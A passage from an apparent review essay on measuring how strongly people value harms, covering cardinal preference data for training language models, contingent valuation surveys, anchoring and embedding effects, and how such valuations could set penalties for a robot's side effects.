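summed over all the items. An answer of $5 pulls the difference in reward towards 5. Given amounts for every pair of replies, they prove, an algorithm that maximises the resulting reward always selects the favourite model.

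This second theorem assumes that utility is linear in money, meaning that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person no matter how many they have already given up. A $5 improvement is then worth five $1 improvements. The assumption is reasonable for small sums, but less so for a harm that someone would pay a month's wages to prevent.

Developers have had reasons to avoid asking people for numbers. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) gives the usual one, that people struggle to assign numerical scores but can rank reliably. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) shows that comparisons recover a detailed ranking from far fewer answers than ratings do, because people differ in what they require for a given rating. But both papers are about recovering a ranking, and a penalty needs more than a ranking. In response to the concerns about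 asking for numbers, Whitfill and Slocum say that money is a familiar scale and that their labellers still compare two replies side by side.

Five hired labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, made more than 25,000 judgements on replies from Chatbot Arena and from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. They said that naming an amount took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer per item than ranking alone. In two examples from the dataset, the stated value was 6.34 for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper answer about data structures, but only 0.13 for a somewhat fuller explanation of the term "nuclear family".

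Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for some values in money and others relative to a reference improvement set at 1, and they included both kinds of answer in the dataset. They paid about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with other labellers. The bonuses discourage careless answers but also reward labellers for guessing what others would say. On a small separate set of items, agreement was about 67 per cent.

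As a check on quality, they trained one model on the amounts and another on the rankings alone, then compared how well each predicted amounts it had not seen. The model trained on amounts had 56 per cent lower squared error. This suggests the amounts contain information that the rankings lack, although part of the advantage arises because only that model was trained to minimise squared error.

They also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model, because their distribution is more peaked than the logistic curve in the model's formula. This is weak evidence, since the logistic curve describes variation in judgements of a single pair and the dataset pools thousands of different pairs.

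### Three experiments

All three experiments compare two training methods. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common method, adjusts a language model using ranked pairs of replies. Whitfill and Slocum's version, *cardinal DPO* (CDPO), uses the squared error on stated amounts instead.

In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so a person could compare them directly. Labellers ranked and priced the replies to each prompt, and DPO and CDPO each used those answers to pick a model. The labellers then said which complete model they preferred. CDPO picked a model they liked at least as much as the alternative in 90.3 per cent of 401 trials, compared with 83.3 per cent for DPO.

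The methods disagreed in only 48 trials, where CDPO was right 91.7 per cent of the time and DPO 33.3 per cent. These percentages add up to more than 100 because either choice counts as correct when the labeller has no preference. They imply that there were 12 such ties, and that the labeller preferred CDPO's choice in 32 of the other 36 trials and DPO's in 4. CDPO was therefore right in 28 more trials than DPO, out of 401 in total. The difference is statistically significant, but Whitfill and Slocum mention in an appendix that they piloted several set-ups and expanded this one after promising results, which can exaggerate an effect.

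This experiment is the closest to setting a penalty, because it tests whether prices for separate changes predict a choice between packages of changes. It does not test whether the prices are too high or too low. If a labeller had tripled every amount, CDPO would still have favoured the same model. But a robot whose penalties are three times too high may stop taking shortcuts that residents would allow.

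The second experiment replaced people with a *reward model*, a program that scores replies. Whitfill and Slocum gave CDPO the exact difference between two replies' scores and gave DPO only the order of the scores. After training, the same reward model gave the CDPO model's replies an average score 50 per cent higher than the DPO model's. CDPO also did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. They conclude that cardinal data would be worth collecting even if a developer could get only a tenth as much of it, although these step counts support a figure closer to a seventh. The labels contained no human error, so the experiment shows the value of knowing exactly how strong each preference is, which no survey provides.

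The third experiment used the amounts from the five labellers to train a real chatbot. Whitfill and Slocum then checked how often each trained model favoured the reply that people had preferred, using pairs it had not seen. They also weighted the pairs by the stated amounts, and by another AI model's (Claude 3.7 Sonnet's) rating of how important the difference was.

| Pairs on which the model favours the preferred reply | DPO | CDPO |
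|---|---|---|
| All pairs, counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

CDPO gives up some accuracy on style and gains some on substance, as a developer would hope. It also won 5.9 per cent of its contests against GPT-4 on a test called Arena-Hard, compared with 3.8 per cent for DPO. But random guessing would score 50 per cent on the unweighted pairs, so neither method learned much about which reply people preferred. The scores also depend heavily on a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. At a lower value, CDPO scored 65 per cent on all pairs and DPO 50 per cent. At a higher value, both scored 34 per cent, worse than chance. CDPO kept its lead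 on the weighted measures at all three values, but the size of the lead is uncertain because the scores vary so much and there are no standard errors.

### From chat replies to damage

Using such amounts as penalties for side effects raises problems that did not arise in the experiments. Nobody paid anything, so the amounts may reflect hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found paid and unpaid answers broadly similar, but say that collecting real money would be ideal.

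They also divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the amounts are. If one labeller's amounts have a standard deviation of $5 and another's have one of $0.50, the same answer of $2 becomes 0.4 for the first and 4 for the second. This makes sense if the two merely use money differently, but if one cares more, it removes the difference the survey was meant to measure.

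Rescaling one person's values by a constant never changes which model that person prefers, so it is harmless in Whitfill and Slocum's theory, which deals with a single developer's preferences. But a penalty for crossing the flower bed has to combine the values of forty residents, and the robot has to weigh the total against a $5 saving. The designer can't subtract an answer in standard deviations from a saving in dollars without a record of how to convert it back to dollars.

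The judgements were also about a different kind of loss. A labeller who reads a poor chat reply loses almost nothing, and no third party suffers. Pricing a better reply may be much easier than pricing damage to a shared garden. None of the reported checks varied the size of a harm to see whether the amounts grew with it. Nor did any apply an adding-up test, which compares the price of a whole with the prices of its parts.

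In a larger, later study, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to price complete chatbots. The participants talked to four models without knowing which was which, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. On average, they would pay 43 cents a week more for a model tuned to their own past ratings than for the standard one, and 33 cents more for a model tuned to everyone's ratings.

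The formats agreed only in part. Ratings and stated payments gave the same favourite 72.3 per cent of the time, the closest match between any two methods in the study. When Kirk and colleagues converted each person's ratings into a ranking, the top model was the one that person had explicitly ranked first in 68.8 per cent of cases. However, the ratings showed a small advantage for personal tuning over general tuning that did not appear in the rankings, which supports the claim that cardinal answers contain extra information. The payments were again hypothetical, and each participant priced a service for personal use.

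### Sliders, lotteries and prices inside a ranking

Money is not the only way to ask how much. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, show a person two robot movements, P and Q, and a slider between them. They call the answers *scale feedback*. The middle means no preference and the ends mean a strong preference. They model the slider's position as

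( r(P) − r(Q) ) / ( α·δ )

with a maximum of 1 and a minimum of −1. The quantity δ is the largest difference in reward between any two movements, and α sets how much of that difference is enough to push the slider to the end. A ranking tells the robot only that P is worth more than Q, whereas a slider position, if accurate, gives an equation for the difference.

In driving simulations, the robot estimated what a user valued more accurately with the slider than with a format in which users picked a favourite or answered "about equal". After 20 questions chosen to be informative, the slider estimates scored 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match, and the others scored 0.77. Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot learned how to serve a drink. Slider answers predicted people's later answers better, but participants did not like the resulting movements significantly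 more, and they found the slider slightly harder to use.

A slider has no fixed unit, because its ends depend on the largest difference each person has in mind. A serious harm and a catastrophic one can also receive the same answer if both fall beyond the end of the slider. Slider answers can still be used to set a penalty if the options differ in task performance as well as harm. The movements in the drink study varied in speed and in whether the drink passed over a pan. A robot could work out from the answers how much speed a person would give up to keep the drink away from the pan. Like the slack in the previous section, that amount measures the harm in units of the task.

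Rankings can also produce prices if the options include money. A resident can rank "flowers crushed, parcel $5 cheaper" against "flowers intact, full price". Their answer shows whether sparing the flowers is worth more or less than $5 to them, and repeating the question with other discounts narrows the range. Households in the Alaska survey made this kind of choice when they voted on escort ships at a stated tax. The theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only rankings that leave out the trade-off.

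Choices between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have stated probabilities, also show how much worse one harm is than another. If a resident is indifferent between a certain mild harm and a one-in-ten chance of a severe one, the severe harm is ten times as bad. This assumes that people weigh each outcome by its probability. Skalse and colleagues show that a complete set of such choices determines the value of every outcome once a zero point and a unit are chosen. Including a known sum of money among the outcomes would supply the unit. Whitfill and Slocum suggest lottery choices as future work.

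Another option is to ask labellers which of two preferences is stronger. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* because they consider numerical scores poorly calibrated. A labeller could then say directly that avoiding the dangerous medical advice matters more than avoiding the spelling error. In their main experiments, models trained on such answers predicted preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the nearest alternative. But they derived the answers from scores that language models had assigned, so the result doesn't show how well people would answer.

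*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid the extra question by treating a quick answer as a sign of a strong preference. In tests with simulated response times, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. But people can reject a spelling error as quickly as they reject bad medical advice, so speed may fail to distinguish easy choices from important ones, just as frequency does.

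Graded labels such as "slightly better" are a further compromise. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses them for training, but the labels don't specify how far apart the grades are. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces them equally by default, while *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) learns the spacing from data. Neither approach expresses the grades in a unit such as dollars or minutes.

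All of these formats assume that people have a stable preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that labellers sometimes answer without having one, or construct it on the spot. Removing the least consistent labellers from existing data reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Whitfill and Slocum's training data can't reveal this inconsistency between people, because only one labeller gave an amount for each item.

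## What coherent valuations require, and whether people have them

A set of valuations is *coherent* if one consistent set of preferences could produce all of them. Incoherent valuations imply several penalties for the same damage, without giving the designer a way to choose between them. A coherent set can still be wrong about what a particular thing, such as a flower bed, is worth.

### Four conditions on a penalty

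The penalty should never fall as the harm increases. If crushing ten tulips includes all the damage of crushing five, the penalty for ten can't be lower. This applies only where people consider each additional change a harm. Carson points out that people may welcome a few more wolves but object to many more.

The parts of a harm, priced in sequence, should sum to the whole:

price of A and B together = price of A + price of B once A has happened

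Suppose residents value the loss of the roses and tulips together at $5, the loss of the roses alone at $4, and the loss of the tulips after the roses are gone at another $4. A robot that crushes both on one trip loses $5 of reward, but a robot that does the same damage on two trips loses $8. The penalty therefore gives the robot an incentive to crush both at once.

Equivalent questions should produce equal values, even if they differ in wording or in the method of asking. Economists call the requirement about method *procedure invariance*. Poe (2016), in *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices*, compares it to weighing. If a balance shows that A is heavier than B, weighing each separately should show the same. Likewise, someone who chooses A over B should ask a higher price to sell A than to sell B. Survey answers often change even when a question is simply reworded.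 Arrow and colleagues mention that fewer people agree with "forbidding" an action than with "not allowing" it.

Finally, a single exchange rate should link money, time and task reward. If residents equate one crossing of the flower bed with both $6 and a 12-minute delay to their parcels, they should value a minute at 50 cents. If they value a minute at $1, a crossing costs $6 when the designer asks about money, but $12 when the designer asks about minutes and converts the answer to dollars.

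### What economic theory allows

Some answers that look inconsistent are compatible with these conditions. For example, a person may value a second rose bush less than the first. Arrow and colleagues accept that each extra unit of something can be worth less as people have more of it, but they find a very abrupt drop unreasonable.

The order of the questions can matter too, depending on the kind of list. In some surveys, each item is added to the ones before it. A resident who has already paid to save the roses has less money left and already has some flowers, so she can pay less for the tulips than if they had come first without being inconsistent. In other surveys, the items are alternatives, and she treats each as the only one on offer. Poe explains that the order should then make no difference, since she has the same money and flowers wherever the tulips appear in the list.

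Coherent valuations can also include a gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay. Carson cites a 1991 result by the economist Michael Hanemann that the gap for a shared good depends partly on how well purchased goods could replace it. A resident who would be just as happy with plants on her balcony should name similar sums for both. If nothing she could buy would make up for the flower bed, she can consistently demand much more than she would pay.

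| Pattern in the answers | Could it come from consistent preferences? |
|---|---|
| Each further unit of harm adds a little less to the price | Yes, if the decline is gradual |
| A price falls when the item comes later in a cumulative list | Yes |
| A price changes with the item's place in a list of alternatives | No |
| People demand more to accept a harm than they would pay to prevent it | Yes, and the gap can be large |
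| A price changes when an equivalent wording replaces the original | No |
| A harm costs less than one of its own parts | No |

### Why the NOAA panel demanded consistency

The NOAA panel gave two reasons for not simply accepting whatever values people state. First, nobody yet knows how to reason about values without assuming some rationality, and without that assumption a judgement about damages would be arbitrary. Second, there is no outside check on passive-use values, so internal consistency was "the least we would need" before trusting that the answers corresponded to anything real.

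Both reasons apply to a learned penalty. A designer who accepts both the $5 and the $8 for the same flowers has no principled way to choose between them, and no market price to settle the question. But consistency is only a minimum requirement. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that shoppers who choose at random from what they can afford will still, on average, buy less of something when its price rises, so they appear to have preferences that they don't have.

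### Attitudes expressed in dollars

*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) argues that people asked to price public goods use dollars to express an attitude, meaning a liking or disliking of a certain strength, and do not consult economic preferences.

Their argument starts from the idea that a person's attitude to a thing depends on how they picture it. The same meat can therefore seem more appealing labelled "95% fat-free" than labelled "5% fat". Economic preferences are supposed to depend on the meat itself, regardless of the label.

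They then argue that one feeling drives many different answers. In a study by Kahneman and Ritov, 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum judged 37 public issues, such as a threat to the peregrine falcon. Each visitor used one of four measures: willingness to pay, political support, importance, or the satisfaction they would expect from contributing. The issues ranked in much the same order on all four measures, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match.

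A study of punitive damages found a similar result. For 28 cases against companies, 899 adults eligible for jury service rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, rated how severely it deserved punishment, or set an award in dollars. The three measures again ranked the cases in much the same order, although there is no reason in economic theory to treat a juror's award like a payment for falcons. Awards rose with the severity of the harm, but outrage ratings stayed the same, so asking people how outrageous a robot's behaviour was might tell a designer little about the damage.

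These correlations are weak evidence against preferences, because someone with a coherent preference for saving falcons would also rate falcons as important and pay more to save them. The next steps of the argument better distinguish the two explanations.

People judge a group of things by a typical member, such as a single oil-soaked bird, and so neglect how many there are. The strength of their feelings also depends on what they compare a thing with. People who each judged only one of two lawsuits set a median award of $5 million for a business fraud and $2 million for a child's serious injury. When others judged both cases together, the medians were $0.5 million for the fraud and $2.5 million for the injury. Kahneman and colleagues explain that people compare a fraud with other frauds unless something makes them compare it with a child's injury.

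The same reversal appeared with public goods. Among people who stated different payments for an environmental problem and a health problem, only 41 per cent offered more for health. When others had to choose which of the two programmes to keep, 66 per cent of the choices favoured health. When both problems came from the same category, payments and choices roughly agreed. A robot's penalties may therefore be more reliable for comparing damage to two plants than for comparing a bruised ankle with damage to a plant.

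The last step is choosing a dollar amount. Kahneman and colleagues liken pricing a public good to assigning numbers to the loudness of sounds without a reference sound. People roughly agree on the ratios but choose very different numbers. In the museum study, differences between the issues explained 4 per cent of the variation in payments, compared with 8 to 16 per cent for the ratings. In the lawsuits, differences between the cases explained 6 per cent of the variation in dollar awards. Taking logarithms of the awards, which shrinks the gap between people who use large numbers and those who use small ones, raised that to 42 per cent.

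Rescaling each person's amounts, as Whitfill and Slocum did, makes sense if these differences between people are arbitrary. Kahneman and colleagues report that people who state high amounts usually differ little, if at all, from others in income or involvement with the environment.

Arbitrary numbers in a question also change people's answers. When researchers first asked people in a survey whether they would pay $5 to save 50,000 seabirds a year, the amount people then named averaged $20.30. When the researchers first asked about $400, the average was $143.12. Estimates of the tallest redwood's height shifted in the same way, from 282 to 844 feet.

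Kahneman and colleagues conclude that better surveys can't solve the problem, because there is no stable ordering of preferences to measure. They would still use public attitudes to guide priorities. Under their proposal, experts and politicians would agree on dollar values for a set of benchmark harms, and the public would say where a new harm falls among them. Anand and Saisubramanian's robot already works somewhat like this, since people supply the labels and designers supply the numbers.

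The evidence comes only from hypothetical questions, many much shorter than the Alaska interview, and Kahneman and colleagues accept that the standard theory may still apply to decisions with real consequences. Supporters of contingent valuation note that answers to survey referendums often predict real votes. Kahneman and colleagues reply that such a survey predicts only a vote with the same wording and context.

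### Orderly answers around an arbitrary starting point

A related view is that people build their preferences while they answer. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) describe two opposing schools, one holding that preferences exist before the question and the other that the task creates them. They say most researchers take a middle position, in which people construct preferences when a choice is new to them. On that view, almost everyone would have to construct a preference when asked to price a robot's damage to a flower bed, because the task is new to them.

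Some answers may have no preference behind them. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people asked the same political questions at different times gave nearly random answers on several issues. According to Arrow and colleagues, close to a quarter of the public will choose "don't know" on most attitude questions if a survey offers it, but the same people pick a definite answer if it doesn't.

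Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested what happens to people's valuations when an arbitrary number influences their first answer. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine and computer accessories, and asked whether they would buy each for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy one of the products. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet the order of their valuations was stable, with more than 95 per cent valuing the keyboard above a trackball.

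The students may not have known what a keyboard was worth, so the next experiment used something people could sample first. 132 people heard 30 seconds of an unpleasant, high-pitched sound. Some then said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then stated the least they would accept, in real payments, to hear the sound for 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents, and the gap did not close over nine rounds.

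Within each group, people demanded more for longer sounds, and the ratios between their prices for different lengths were about the same in both groups. Someone who saw only one group could easily conclude that its members knew what the noise was worth to them. In terms of the penalty formula, the ratios were stable but the overall scale was arbitrary. Going from 40 cents to 60 is a 50% increase, the same as the increase from 10 cents to 15 per household, which made the delivery robot go round the flower bed.

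Further experiments tested possible remedies:

- **Larger payments.** With sounds ten times as long and higher pay, people with high social security numbers demanded an average of $5.76 and people with low ones $3.55. The number had no detectable effect on how annoying they ranked the sound among other nuisances, such as missing a bus.
- **Competition.** When people bid against each other for the chance to be paid to listen, bids converged within each group, but towards that group's own arbitrary level.
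- **More reference prices.** People who met prices of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising order demanded 45 cents for the last sound, compared with 63 cents for people who met them in falling order. The first price had a stronger influence than the latest one.
- **No money at all.** People chose between listening to the sound and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. If the opening question mentioned one minute of sound, they would listen for up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink. If it mentioned three minutes, they would listen for up to 162.

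The last result matters for slack because users set slack in units of the task, such as minutes, and an arbitrary number in the question can shift those answers as well as answers in dollars.

The samples were small and mostly students, but a much larger experiment found a similar influence on how people value their health. Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, surveyed 1,494 people in Spain about how much of their spending they would give up for perfect health. They varied the first sacrifice they proposed, from an eighth to a half of a person's spending, and estimated its effect on the final answer at between 29 and 43 per cent. In the filtered sample, only about half of the respondents gave consistent answers across the questions, even though most people have thought about their health far more than about a shared flower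 bed.

In some cases people may not even know whether an experience is good or bad. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which people didn't know this even after sampling the experience. If the same is true of some side effects, a survey could get the sign of the penalty wrong as well as its size.

### Hausman's verdict and Carson's reply

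Hausman draws the harshest conclusion, that respondents are often "essentially inventing their answers on the fly" and that the data are therefore useless for serious analysis. His evidence is hypothetical bias, the large gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, and embedding, which he considers the hardest to fix. Poe quotes him as saying that surveys must reliably pass the adding-up test before their answers can be treated as coherent preferences. Until researchers solve these problems, Hausman would give such studies "zero weight in public decision-making".

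Carson replies that the same anomalies appear in markets. The gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept is similar in surveys and in real transactions, and students fail the adding-up test when they buy coffee and pizza. Car dealers routinely sell extras to customers who would not otherwise have bought them. If economists use market prices despite these patterns, Carson sees no reason to reject surveys because of them. He considers the main objections from the 1990s either answered or shown to describe human behaviour in general. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), another response to Hausman, makes the more modest claim that the debate is still open and dismissing the method is unwarranted.

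Poe describes further parallels between surveys and real choices. Gamblers outside a casino tended to choose a bet with a likely, modest win over one with an unlikely, large win, but asked a higher price to sell the second bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment to discredit this finding, but their results confirmed it. In another study with real money, people offered $2.40 (Canadian) for a pack of orange juice when it came first in a list and $1.67 when it followed larger bundles. Poe concludes that researchers should judge surveys by whether they match real choices, and that anomalies found in both count in the surveys' favor.

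The reply works if the aim is to predict what people will do, but it helps less if the aim is to learn how bad a harm is. Ariely and colleagues also found anomalies when real money was at stake, but concluded instead that market choices need not reveal what people truly prefer. Carson himself accepts that choices can reflect mistakes, and that someone must eventually judge whether to respect those choices anyway.

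Incoherent valuations may also cause more harm in a penalty than in a shop. A customer who is talked into buying an extra pays for it once, but an agent that is penalized $5 for doing some damage in one trip and $8 for doing the same damage in two will choose the single trip every time.

### How fitting a penalty hides incoherence

These problems may not be visible in a trained penalty function, because it gives each outcome a single number, and single numbers always form a consistent order. Suppose residents, taken together, value the difference between a flattened flower bed and a damaged one at $4, and between a damaged bed and an intact one at $6. They should then value the difference between a flattened bed and an intact one at $10, but when asked directly they say $4. Training that minimises squared error, as Whitfill and Slocum's method does, would fit these three differences as $2,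 $4 and $6. The fitted values add up, but none matches the residents' answer to the corresponding question. With the direct answer of $4, the robot would have crossed the flowers, but with the fitted $6 it stays on the pavement.

Rankings have the same problem because people's choices can be circular. Someone may prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) describes such cycles as well documented, although standard models rule them out by design. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) criticizes the reward models used to train chatbots for the same limitation and proposes a model that can represent cycles. Such a model may suit a developer comparing replies, but a robot that subtracts a penalty from its task reward still needs a single number for that penalty.

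Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an exact test for the Bradley–Terry model. The test is to add the log-odds of each comparison, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), around every closed loop of options. A single set of rewards can reproduce the data only if every loop sums to zero. Developers usually fit the model whether or not the data meet this condition, and Xing shows that the fitted rewards can reverse the true ranking even when the majority prefers the better option in every comparison.

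To see how, suppose a robot might leak oil into the soil, flatten some tulips or bend one stem. The leak is the worst, but its effects are hard to see:

| Comparison | Share who pick the first as worse |
|---|---|
| Oil leak or flattened tulips | 55% |
| Oil leak or bent stem | 55% |
| Flattened tulips or bent stem | 73% |

The majority is right each time. But the log-odds around the loop sum to about 1 instead of 0, so no set of penalties fits all the votes exactly. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their total share of votes. That gives the tulips 118 points (45 + 73), the leak 110 and the stem 72. The robot therefore learns that flattening tulips is worse than leaking oil, and more votes in the same proportions won't correct this error.

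Xing attributes such errors to limited attention. A vote near 50–50 can mean that two options are almost equally good, or that people can't easily see the difference. Xing found more circularity in Chatbot Arena votes than chance would explain. Even if votes pass the loop test, the rewards can still be wrong. If people consistently favour familiar formats, for example, their votes can fit a single set of rewards perfectly even when the familiar options aren't better.

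Some developers remove the inconsistencies before fitting the final model. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) detects cycles and near-ties, and corrects or gives less weight to answers that contradict a model trained on human-verified data. This may produce a better chatbot, but the finished model no longer shows how often people contradicted themselves.

Economists who fit models to survey answers face a similar difficulty. Leamer and Lustig (2017) tried models that allow some respondents to use rules of thumb instead of weighing costs and benefits, and their conclusions depended on which rules they included. They warn that making the analysis more credible is likely to expose "an uncomfortable amount of fragility".

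Designers therefore have to test the raw answers for coherence before any fitting. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions in later sessions, rewording them without changing their meaning, and randomising their order. Some tests also need separate groups of people. Arrow and colleagues rejected asking each respondent about several sizes of harm, because people would then make their answers consistent but no more realistic. In the noise experiments, each person's prices rose sensibly with the length of the sound, and researchers could see that the overall price level was arbitrary only by comparing groups that had started from different numbers.

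## Embedding effects: one harm priced alone or among others

Because of the *embedding effect*, residents may put a much higher price on damage to their roses when asked only about the roses than when the roses come third in a list or are part of a larger damaged garden. This affects learned penalties because labellers usually judge one action at a time, and the agent adds their judgements together.

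### Three patterns under one name

*Nesting* concerns a whole and one of its parts. Suppose one group of residents would pay $4 to protect the roses, and another group would pay $4 to protect the whole garden, roses included. Economic theory requires only that the garden be worth at least as much as the roses. Carson (1997) points out in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* that equal prices are consistent with the theory if the rest of the garden adds no value, though few people who like a garden would value the rest of it at nothing.

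Equal prices can also come from a poor question. In Carson's example, a habitat shelters five endangered species. Researchers tell one group that buying the land will protect all five, and tell another that it will protect two. The second group may assume that buying the land will protect all five anyway, in which case both groups price the same thing.

*Sequence* means that a harm's price depends on its position in the list. The roses get a lower price when they come after the tulips and the lawn than when they come first. *Failure to add up* means that when people price each part as an addition to the earlier ones, the prices sum to more or less than the price of the whole.

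Prices that fail to add up are inconsistent, even though prices can fall along a cumulative list without any inconsistency. According to Carson and Hanemann's 2005 handbook chapter on contingent valuation, Carson and Mitchell recommended in 1995 that economists avoid the word "embedding" because researchers have used it both for results that economic theory predicts and for results that contradict it.

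### Rescue equipment and disaster preparedness

The word became popular through *Valuing Public Goods* (1992), by Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch. They ran a telephone survey in the Vancouver area with three groups. One group named the most they would pay each year for better environmental services, a category that included preparing for disasters. They then said how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that smaller sum should go to rescue equipment and trained personnel. Another group started with disaster preparedness, and the last group priced only the equipment and personnel. The average answers were:

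| | Started with environmental services | Started with disaster preparedness | Priced rescue equipment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

In the bottom row, the amount offered for the same equipment falls from $123 to $14 as the survey places it inside larger and larger categories. Kahneman and Knetsch later called this "regular" embedding. They called the pattern along the diagonal "perfect" embedding, where each group's opening answer is about the same even though each category contains the next. The medians of $50, $50 and $25 fit that description less well, since the median offer for the equipment alone was half that for disaster preparedness. Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, also distinguishes two embedding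 effects in these data.

Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. People may get about as much of that satisfaction from contributing to rescue equipment as from contributing to the whole environment, which would explain why they offered similar sums for both. The economist Glenn Harrison replied that labeling people's motives does not help predict what they do. Carson agrees that motives hardly matter as long as people would really pay. He adds that the economic model of "warm glow" describes voluntary gifts, whereas most contingent valuation surveys propose a tax.

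The economist Kerry Smith severely criticised the quality of the study, and Carson says most economists would expect regular embedding anyway. Carson also went back to an older claim, repeated by Kahneman and Knetsch, that Toronto residents would pay "only slightly higher" taxes to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area, Muskoka. He read the amounts off Kahneman's original graph and found that the figure for all the lakes was 50 per cent higher. Neither publication reported a statistical test. An extra 50 per cent still seems little for a whole province, but it only weakly supports the idea that people ignore what they are buying.

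For a penalty, the motive matters more than Harrison suggests. A resident might pay $4 to feel that she has helped protect the estate, but she would not necessarily pay another $4 for the same feeling each time a survey included another plant.

### The sum that should match

The economist Peter Diamond proposed the *adding-up test* in 1996 to check the condition that parts priced in sequence sum to the whole. In symbols,

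V(A and B) = V(A) + V(B given A)

where V is willingness to pay. "B given A" means the price of B to someone who already has A and has already paid for it. Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality"*, quotes Diamond's example of cleaning up a river basin in Montana. One group prices a partial clean-up and another prices a complete one. Researchers tell a third group that the government has already committed itself to the partial clean-up, explain what that will cost them, and ask what they would pay to make it complete. The first and third answers should add up to the second.

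Consistent people can fail a version of the test that prices A and B separately and adds the results, because in V(A) + V(B), B is valued as if A had never happened. *Shots fired at the end of a debate on contingent valuation* (2025), a post on an economics blog, defines the test this way.

In Carson and Hanemann's example, people in Chicago would pay $100 for cleaner air at home and then $30 more for cleaner air at the Grand Canyon. When the survey reverses the order, they would pay $60 for the Grand Canyon and then $70 for Chicago. Both orders total $130, so the answers pass Diamond's test. But adding the amounts for whichever place came first, $100 and $60, gives $160, which overstates the value of the package by $30 even though the answers are consistent.

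Diamond's version is harder to run because it needs one more group than there are goods, and one or more of the groups must imagine having already received something and paid for it. Carson and Hanemann doubt that people take this seriously. They also object to the test itself, using the example of a traveller who would pay $50 for a shabby hotel room when no other is available. Once she has that room, and her employer has refunded the $50, she would pay $200 for a luxury room. To pass the test, she would have to be willing to pay $250 for both rooms together, which they find implausible.

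The story is less convincing than it first appears. If the traveller would pay $50 to have the shabby room rather than no room, and another $200 to have the luxury room as well, then the two steps are worth $250 to her. The total looks absurd only if $200 is what she would pay for the luxury room with nowhere else to sleep. Survey respondents could easily make the same mistake by pricing the second item as if they did not have the first.

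### Why the order can matter so much

Carson, Nicholas Flores and Hanemann proved in 1998 that people would pay less for a good the later it comes in a list of purchases, if they want more of each good as their income rises and the goods are substitutes. Goods are substitutes when having one reduces the desire for another.

Critics accept the direction of the effect but think it should be small, because the payments are a tiny part of most incomes and the Grand Canyon seems a poor substitute for Chicago. Carson and Hanemann reply that most of a household's budget is already committed, so a modest payment can take a large share of the money people feel free to spend. They also argue that intuitions about substitutes come from shops, where people see a price and choose how much to buy. With clean air or a shared flower bed, everyone gets the same amount and nobody can adjust it, so the effect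 depends on how much a fixed change in the amount of one good alters the price people would pay for another.

They show the difference with estimates of British demand for food and clothing. When clothing prices rise by 1 per cent, people buy only 0.08 per cent more food, and when food prices rise by 1 per cent, they buy 0.21 per cent more clothing, so the two goods look like weak substitutes. But if the government fixed the quantities, 1 per cent more clothing would cut what people would pay for extra food by about 2.6 per cent, and 1 per cent more food would cut what they would pay for extra clothing by about 7.2 per cent. These effects are larger because people who barely change what they buy when prices move need a large price change before they are content with a quantity they did not choose.

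This proves that consistent preferences can produce large sequence effects. Proving that such preferences explain the fall from $123 to $14 in Vancouver would require similar estimates for rescue equipment and environmental services.

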